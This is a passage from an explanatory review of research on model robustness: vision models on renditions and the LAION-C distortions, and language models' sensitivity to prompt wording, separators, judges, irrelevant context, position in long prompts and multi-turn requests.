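The model trained on natural images still scored 17.8% on renditions. Each test has at least 200 classes, so random guessing would score less than 1%. Some of what the model learned from photographs therefore carried over to drawings.

Another experiment added growing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Natural images therefore seem to teach features useful for recognising renditions, even if a model needs some renditions before it can use those features well. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, with quickly diminishing returns.

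The researchers also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images while keeping the total dataset size fixed. The paper's text puts the best ratio between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. These ranges overlap only at 1:1. The best ratio also depends on how much weight a developer gives each domain, and the researchers weighted them equally.

### What the filter leaves uncertain

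The strict classifiers labelled only the clearest cases and left 63.7% of LAION unassigned, including collages, photographs with large stylised elements and many ordinary photographs. The set of natural images therefore differs from a random sample of LAION in other ways besides lacking renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect images that combine natural and rendition styles to be especially useful for learning to recognise renditions. The mixed training sets avoid this problem because both of their components passed the same strict filter.

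The filter did not control which objects appeared in each set. If some of the tested objects are common in LAION's drawings but rare in its photographs, adding drawings would also teach the model about those objects. This effect probably explains little of the 23-point gain, because it should also have raised accuracy on photographs, which fell slightly.

The accepted images must also include some renditions. If 98% of the 57 million accepted images were natural, about a million were not, although some of those would be ambiguous images rather than renditions. Because even a few renditions help a lot when a model has seen many photographs, the score of 17.8% may overstate what a model can learn from photographs alone.

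The hand labels seem fairly reliable. Two more of the researchers relabelled 3,000 images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them. A different definition of a rendition might give different numbers, and the experiments covered only one network design and one pair of domains.

### Distortions designed to be absent from the web

The problem of contamination also affects synthetic corruptions. ImageNet-C, a standard test of robustness to corruption, uses effects such as blur, noise and compression artefacts, all of which are common in web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that they hoped would be new even to models trained on the web:

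- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of an image with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image in short, roughly vertical strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with up to 1,000 overlapping figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
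- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The LAION-C benchmark contains more than 130,000 images, made by applying each of its distortions at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Across 58 vision models, average scores on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even at its highest strengths, whereas scores on LAION-C were much lower and varied more between models.

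Li and colleagues made three checks of whether LAION-C was further from web data than ImageNet-C. In one, they searched LAION for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images, which shows that ImageNet-C is contaminated but leaves open whether LAION-C is too. In another, they took the lower scores on LAION-C as a sign of novelty. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen the distortion strengths so that either people or a particular vision model would do no better than chance at the highest level, and any test made harder in this way would produce lower scores.

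The best evidence in the LAION-C paper is the distance between two collections of images, computed from the average and spread of features that a CLIP model extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is less typical of web images overall. Individual images in LAION could still have the same distortions, because the distance only compares whole collections. The web probably contains some pictures similar to those with the glitch effect, because the code for that effect was inspired by a publicly available program.

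### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory over 11,400 trials in total. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The table compares them with EVA-G, which had the highest overall score of any model in the published results. Random guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
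|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Two general-purpose models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. ResNet50, trained only on ImageNet, averaged 19.9%. A few years earlier, people far outperformed the best models on distorted images.

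The 55.2% overall score for the best person combines the top student's score on each distortion, because each student saw only two of the six. The time limit may have lowered people's scores. EVA-G's advantage comes entirely from the three distortions that cover objects or change their brightness.

The models also seem to succeed in a different way from people. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and a person were right or wrong on the same images, using

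κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If both are right 60% of the time, they agree by chance on 52% of images (0.6² + 0.4²). If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.375. A value of 1 means that they make mistakes on exactly the same images, and the models' values were at most about 0.45.

At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly more often than people do. The researchers think these models rely on what remains of the background. This helps in LAION-C because the photographs come from ImageNet, where objects still appear against their usual backgrounds. High accuracy on a new distortion can therefore depend on a familiar shortcut, such as identifying a hidden boat from a strip of water, which would fail if the boat were in a garage.

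### Exposure or generalisation

These experiments support two explanations of how web data makes models robust. One is that the models don't need to generalise, because their broad training data already covers the kinds of images in tests that were out-of-distribution for an ImageNet model. The other is that learning from many kinds of images also helps a model with kinds it has never seen.

For renditions, exposure clearly has the larger effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that, on most rendition tests, models trained on natural images reached only about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples of LAION. This ratio barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. It should have risen if more photographs could make up for the lack of drawings. However, larger samples from the same pool of photographs add quantity more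 than variety, so a broader range of photographs might help more.

Li and colleagues found evidence of both effects in a single model. They further trained a large CLIP model, already fine-tuned on ImageNet, on more than 336,000 images with the six LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, which shows how much exposure to particular distortions can help. But the model had scored far above chance even before this training, which required some generalisation unless LAION contains many such distortions.

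It is harder to say how much of this generalisation comes from broad data, because the strongest models in the comparison are also larger and have newer designs than the weakest. A clean test would train the same network on increasingly varied sets of images, none of which contain the tested distortion. LAION-C may become less useful for this over time, because Li and colleagues have published its images online and future web datasets could include them, although they ask others not to train on it.

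## Tests that reword or reformat the prompt

The image models in the previous section receive a picture and a fixed list of classes. A language model has to work out its task from a prompt, and people word and format the same task in many ways. To test how much this affects a model's answers, researchers put the same questions into several templates, which are fixed texts with a gap for the question, and compare the results.

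In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. The table shows three of these templates, each filled in with an invented question about which planet is closest to the Sun.

| Part of the prompt | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Select the correct answer based on your understanding." | "After considering the options, choose the best possible answer." | "From the options below, select the response that you believe is correct." |
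| Options | [A] Venus, [B] Mercury, [C] Earth, [D] Mars | A: Venus, B: Mercury, C: Earth, D: Mars | 1. Venus, 2. Mercury, 3. Earth, 4. Mars |
| Form of the answer | "Option" and the choice | "Answer:" and the choice | Not specified |

The correct choice is B in the first two forms and 2 in the third, but the model needs the same knowledge each time.

### Four measures of sensitivity

The simplest measure of sensitivity to format is the spread, a model's accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst. The spread tends to grow with the number of formats tested. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected spread is about 3.3 standard deviations with 12 formats and 4.1 with 30. A single odd format can also produce a large spread. The standard deviation of accuracy over all the formats depends less on the extremes.

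Someone choosing between models may care more about whether their order changes. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of K models by

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8. Hua and colleagues average ρ over all pairs of templates. A high average does not rule out sensitivity, as *AlienBench* (2026) points out, because a rewording that moves every model's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

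These three measures don't track results on individual questions. Suppose a model answers the first eight of ten questions correctly with one template and the last eight with another. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so the spread and the standard deviation are zero, but the result has changed on four questions. The fourth measure, agreement per question, detects these changes. Researchers can count the questions on which the result is the same with every template, or compute κ, the chance-corrected measure of agreement that Li and colleagues used to compare people with vision models.

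### Early findings

Much of the early work used prompts that contain worked examples. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that reordering the examples alone could change accuracy greatly, and that a good order for one model often did not suit another. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this result and a later one by Bertsch and colleagues, who found that order mattered much less when a prompt contained hundreds of examples.

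Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a method that varies only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, though this was the worst case rather than a typical one.

Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models, finding that the choice of paraphrase changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. In a master's thesis that reviews this work, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) adds that larger models were not reliably more stable. Cao and colleagues had found that average performance improved between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, but the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156.

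### One separator character

Su and colleagues made a much smaller change. Their prompts contained solved multiple-choice questions followed by a new one, and they varied only the character between the examples, trying 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and line breaks. The table gives the spread in percentage points on three benchmarks: MMLU (school and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA.

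| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | – | – |

Some of these spreads come from unusually low scores with one or two separators. GPT-4o scored 33.0% on MMLU with a question mark as the separator and 48.9% with a colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 separators. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2-9B scored 65.0% with a question mark and at least 79.0% with every other separator. Llama-3.1-70B's scores on CommonsenseQA were much more scattered, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

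No separator was best for every model. An exclamation mark gave Gemma, Qwen and the larger Llama model their best MMLU scores, but it gave GPT-4o its third-worst.

Su and colleagues also claim that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead, but their full MMLU results support a weaker claim. When the three smallest models all used the same separator, Qwen2.5-7B came first with 25 separators, Gemma-2-9B came first with the other five, and Llama-3.1-8B never came first. Llama-3.1-8B could lead only if different models used different separators.

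Part of the problem may be that the models fail to detect where one example ends and the next begins. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator to the prompt, average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark they report. But the models did not always become more stable. Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, but its spread also grew, from 29.1 to 46.4 points.

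### How much comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how researchers score answers. Many earlier tests used option-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. If a template makes the model likely to begin with "I have chosen", every option is improbable at that point, and the most probable one may differ from the one the model would have chosen in a written answer.

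Rigid rules for matching written answers can cause similar errors. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, one standard rule gives "Fifty years" a score of only 0.5 when the reference answer is "50 years".

The researchers therefore let the models write out their answers. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and had it judge whether the two answers matched. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash itself.

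On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was 28 percentage points with option-likelihood scoring and 0.5 percentage points with the judge. Rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, using the same models for both scoring methods.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
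| ARC-Challenge | Four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1-8B and three closed models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(For conventional scoring on NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59.)

The MATH result fits the explanation because the conventional scoring there already uses algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, leaving a judge little to correct. The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 with the judge.

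The correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond shows that the judge did not stabilise every ranking. When Hua and colleagues included the three closed models, the correlation rose to 0.90. That may be because these models are much stronger than the open ones, and changing the template rarely reverses a large difference. The higher figure is therefore little help to someone choosing between models of similar ability.

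The scoring objection also applies to the separator results. Su and colleagues appear to have scored the open models by option likelihood. For GPT-4o, they used a filter that searches for a letter in certain phrases, after an earlier filter had failed to read the answers correctly. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge in their tests and 83% in Hua and colleagues' tests, which used a judge. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that Su and colleagues' scoring missed many answers that the model could have given.

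However, Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates contain no worked examples, so their results do not show how much of the separator effect would remain if a judge scored the answers.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related artefact in which option-likelihood scores depend on how the options are worded. Scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase narrowed the gap between English and Spanish results. The effect also appeared in two models with 120 billion parameters.

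### Stable averages and changing answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The model had answered each question with each of the 12 templates. The table shows how often all 12 answers to a question were marked the same, whether right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result with all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
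| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the result did change at least once on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy was almost constant, the result still changed on 7 of the 50 questions, so gains on some questions evidently cancelled losses on others. Such a change in which questions a model answers correctly is called per-example instability, and an unchanged average can hide it.

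Requiring twelve identical results is strict, because a single different result fails the test. Agreement between pairs of templates, measured by κ, was 0.81 over all six benchmarks and 0.67 on GPQA Diamond. For a model that is right half the time, these values mean that two templates give different results on about 9% and 16% of questions, respectively. These differences have little effect on a benchmark average, but they can change whether a person who asks a question once gets the right answer.

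Some of these changes may come from tiny rounding differences in the hardware rather than from the wording. Hua and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, which should produce the same answer each time, but these differences can still change the output. They do not compare their results with repeated runs of a single template, which would show how large this effect is.

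Sadrieh's results suggest that finding one good template would not solve the problem. He tested four models from two families and found that a single template was rarely the best or worst for every question. The interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples on average, and for more than 70% on two of the tasks, meaning that wording that helped with one example hurt with another.

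A model's answers can also be consistent across repeated runs of one prompt but change when the prompt is reworded slightly. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports this for models asked to pick the most important genes from experimental data. Repeated runs of the same prompt produced nearly the same list, but two similar prompts produced different lists. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may have been a proper response to the instructions.

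### Judges have prompts too

Rewording the instructions can also change the judgments of models used as judges. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same material to judge with five versions of the instructions. Agreement (κ) was 0.89 when they repeated identical instructions. Across the reworded versions, it averaged 0.40 according to their table, though their text gives 0.24. Human annotators who received the same rewordings reached 0.80.

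Agreement averaged 0.28 when the models rated open-ended responses from 1 to 10, and 0.47 when they compared an answer with a known correct one on a five-point scale. Hua and colleagues gave their judge a task similar to the second, but asked for a yes-or-no decision, which leaves less room for disagreement. Their judge agreed well with the students overall (κ = 0.92), though less well on NarrativeQA (0.67), and a different judge gave similar results on ARC-Challenge. The concern about judges is therefore more serious for open-ended writing than for multiple-choice tests.

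Subasic and colleagues also compared the effect of rewording with that of random sampling. They tested the reworded instructions with the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token, set close to zero. When they raised it to 0.7 and repeated identical instructions, κ fell to 0.39, about the same as for the reworded instructions.

### What may happen inside the model

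A language model converts a prompt into hidden states, lists of numbers that each of its layers transforms in turn, and uses the last of them to predict the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, asked how much the prediction can change between two prompts with the same meaning. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for the two prompts at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability of the correct token y. If the states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near h₀, gives

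log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀),

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in h₀. The size of this difference is at most

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

For example, if ‖g‖ is 0.05 and the states are 10 apart, the log probabilities can differ by up to 0.5, so one probability can be up to 1.65 times the other.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, while the gradient shrank. The product of the two tended to rise. In an image network, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together over much of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning.

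This comparison is limited because Liu and Chu scaled every state of the image network to length 1, so no two states could be more than 2 apart. The value of 70 must come from unscaled states, and part of the growth may come from longer states rather than a larger difference between the prompts. A distance of 70 may also be too large for the straight-line approximation. Finally, the bound only limits how much the prediction can change, so the prediction may change little even when the bound is large.

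In another experiment, forcing the hidden states of the two prompts to match at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity to wording. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through these states, but it does not explain why the states differ.

Typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu think this is because a typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas their paraphrases replaced at most three words. Reordering the words in a template had a larger effect than replacing a word with a synonym.

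Liu and Chu also found that, in all but two of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. This need not be alarming, because the next token after a prompt often starts a phrase such as "The answer is", which depends on the template. On multiple-choice questions, they track the probability that the next token is the correct option, the same kind of quantity that made option-likelihood scores unstable for Hua and colleagues. Liu and Chu's account may therefore explain unstable scores better than it explains changes in the answers that models write.

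Sadrieh reports that Aissi and colleagues (2025) found that models' hidden states group prompts more by shared words than by shared meaning. This is compatible with Liu and Chu's results, since two prompts with the same meaning but few shared words would then start far apart.

Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism specific to separators. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They then removed parts of the prompt to measure how much each affected the output, and found that the correct key had about 25% more influence with a line break than with a space. Line breaks are also by far the most common of the separators they counted in Tulu, a public fine-tuning dataset. Familiarity could explain why line breaks work well, but Su and colleagues did not vary the training data to test this.

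### A test with medical questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested two general models (GPT-3.5 and Llama3) and three medical models (BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions for medical students. Each model answered 100 questions in their original form, 100 with medical terms replaced by synonyms, and 100 with changes to sentence structure.

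The paper concludes that accuracy fell from 98–99% on the original questions to 94–95% after changes to sentence structure. These figures match its table of response rates, the share of responses that were valid. Alkaeed notes that a valid response can still be clinically wrong. The other measures are how closely a response resembles the reference answer and whether the model followed its instructions. None of these measures shows how often rewording changed a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

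The paper describes one such case, in which a patient's diagnosis changed from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema. Its abstract also warns of incorrect dosages, but the paper reports no measurements of dosing errors. Some of the substitutions may also have changed the meaning. "Pyrexia" is a fair replacement for "fever", but another example replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. The experiment gives some evidence that rewording affects how these older models respond, but very little evidence about the risk to patients.

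### Models released in 2026

Results for newer models are few and mixed. *AlienBench* prompts models to imagine a creature from another planet and scores how novel its structure is. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings, the largest shift of any model in the test. Each average came from only 10 responses. The two highest averages came from a prompt that described the creature as having "evolved" and one that requested a description of its appearance and way of life. These prompts add information or request more detail, so a careful human writer might also respond differently to them.

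*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter check on meaning. Its prompts describe choices such as whether to protect a watercolour painting or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of them, and the researchers kept only the 262 rewordings that two judges accepted. Four models each answered every rewording four times. The researchers found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. As with Hua and colleagues' benchmarks, a stable average could still hide opposite changes on individual prompts.

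## Tests that add or rearrange context

Researchers have tested four ways of changing the text around a question while keeping the question the same: adding irrelevant text, moving the relevant text, lengthening the prompt, and spreading a request over several turns of a conversation. These changes are hard to separate because irrelevant text also makes a prompt longer, and an extra turn also adds the model's earlier reply.

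### One irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

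Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95.0% of the original problems with step-by-step reasoning but only 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version of 6.0% of the problems. This measure is strict because each problem had about 40 versions. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each would get all 40 right only 67% of the time. The researchers chose 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, which probably exaggerates the drop a little.

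Added sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy to 63.1%, while unrelated ones lowered it to 80.7%. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

Irrelevant context still distracts models much newer than Codex. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that these affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Akimitsu's 2026 results on economics problems are consistent with this.

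Text that does not contain the answer can also help a model answer correctly. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". When a sentence about people speaking Russian in Russia came first, the model's top choices included "Spanish".

### Moving the relevant text

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and 20 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. It then moved that passage to different positions while keeping the others in the prompt. The table shows accuracy for two models of the time.

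| Position of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st of 20 passages | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Only the passage with the answer | 88.3% | 76.1% |

In "Lost in the Middle", GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the middle of the supplied passages than when it had no passages at all. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points with the answer's position, so the U-shaped curve the paper is known for was already much weaker in some models than in others.

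Later tests with longer prompts gave a different pattern. *HELMET* (2024) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the relevant text was near the end. They often did better when it was in the middle than when it was at the start.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared models' accuracy on problems placed in the middle and at the end of filler text. When the filler consisted of other questions without solutions, five models scored 22 to 94 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end of prompts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, the drop was 14 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 76 for MiMo-v2-Flash. Four newer models also lost accuracy with this filler, but when it included solutions, three of them stayed within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. The effect of position therefore depends heavily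 on the surrounding text. Unsolved questions may be especially disruptive because a model can answer one of them instead of the intended question.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers one of the two main explanations for the U-shaped curve. It derives the curve from the structure of transformers, in which the first and last tokens have the strongest influence on the output. In a small Qwen model, this pattern persisted through the first 100 steps of training, and the dip in the middle became relatively deeper. The paper calls the curve inevitable, but it measured influence rather than accuracy, and *HELMET*'s results show that accuracy need not follow the same curve.

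Another paper called *Lost in the Middle* (2025) tested the role of training. Models trained to recall information from the whole text came to favour its beginning, and those trained on tasks that mostly required recent text favoured the end. Training on both kinds of task produced the U shape. The paper also found that architecture affected these preferences, so the two explanations are compatible.

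### Random letters before a question

The Liverpool and Napoli example comes from a large experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They made a vocabulary of random letter strings, removed any that were common English words, and assembled ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They placed these before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (professional and academic subjects), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA. Eight models answered each question 20 times without added text and twice with each context.

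Let Δᵢ be a model's accuracy on question i with the added text, minus its accuracy without it. Instability (INS) is the average size of this change over all N questions, whether it is a gain or a loss:

INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N.

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss on the tenth of questions where the model loses most. An invented set of ten questions shows how both work:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
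|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without added text (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy with added text (%) | 100 | 100 | 95 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 85 | 20 | 0 |
| Change (points) | 0 | 0 | −5 | −50 | 0 | −10 | +10 | +45 | +10 | 0 |

Average accuracy is 63% both times. The sizes of the changes add up to 130 points, so INS is 13 points. The worst tenth is question 4 alone, so WTD is 50 points.

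Some of this change would occur by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy will differ by about 13 points on average between two sets of 20 trials, even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing two sets of results from the trials without added text and computing both measures on them, then subtracted the average for each measure from its observed value. In the invented example, chance accounts for about 6 points of INS, leaving about 7.

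The next table gives each model's largest value on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points, with INS and WTD corrected for noise.

| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest INS | Highest WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
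| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy hardly changed, but it lost up to 12.2 points on its worst-affected tenth of questions. Mistral Large 3 lost up to 53.2 points on its worst-affected tenth. As with Hua and colleagues' templates, a stable average hid changes on individual questions. Some averages did change, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on SimpleQA.

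The noise correction makes a large difference for the stronger models, reducing GPT-5.5's loss from an observed 28.9 points to 12.2. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, using half of the trials to pick the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. This gave losses of 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA Diamond, where both models had their highest WTD. The losses therefore do not come only from selecting unlucky results.

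The affected questions differed almost completely between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Of the 50 questions on which each model's performance fell most, two models typically shared about 8, compared with 5 expected by chance. Yet each model's changes were repeatable, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.87 between two halves of its trials. Testing one model is therefore of little use for predicting which questions another will do worse on. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected. A model's results tended to change more on questions it already answered inconsistently, but this inconsistency did not predict whether the results would get better or worse.

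### Context length and reasoning effort

Even ten tokens of random letters produced some instability. Longer contexts generally produced more, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail loss stopped growing at 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000. Different lengths also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

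Zhang and colleagues also tried random words, web pages, and earlier questions with their answers. All three made GPT-5.4 unstable, so the effect is not limited to meaningless text. Earlier questions and answers had the highest INS, perhaps because they most resembled the task.

In the main experiments, six models ran with reasoning switched off, and gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Low reasoning effort greatly reduced GPT-5.4's instability, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce the model's worst-tail loss further. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

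One of the published examples suggests why reasoning helps. When GPT-5.4 was asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without added text, it first answered 19, then worked through the calculation and corrected itself to 20. With the random letters, it again began with 19 but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. A model that has to answer before it calculates can make the calculation fit its first answer. Inspection showed that high reasoning effort removed most of GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but the model still sometimes applied a wrong rule or solved a different problem from the one asked.

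In Olmo 3, instability appeared during pretraining and rose again when the model was trained to imitate sample answers, although its accuracy changed little at that stage. Gemma 4 12B's WTD rose from 24.5 points before its later training to 40.7 after. The researchers scored these smaller models using a form of option-likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues had found unstable, so some of the increase may not appear in written answers.

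### Requests spread over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models handle a request that arrives piece by piece. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add who his opponent is, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

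GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them. GPT-4o-mini then played the user, choosing which piece to reveal at each turn and rewording it to fit the conversation. The researchers compared this with two single-turn versions, one with the original instruction and one with a list of all the pieces. They ran 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks, ten times for each version. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

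| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing data in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

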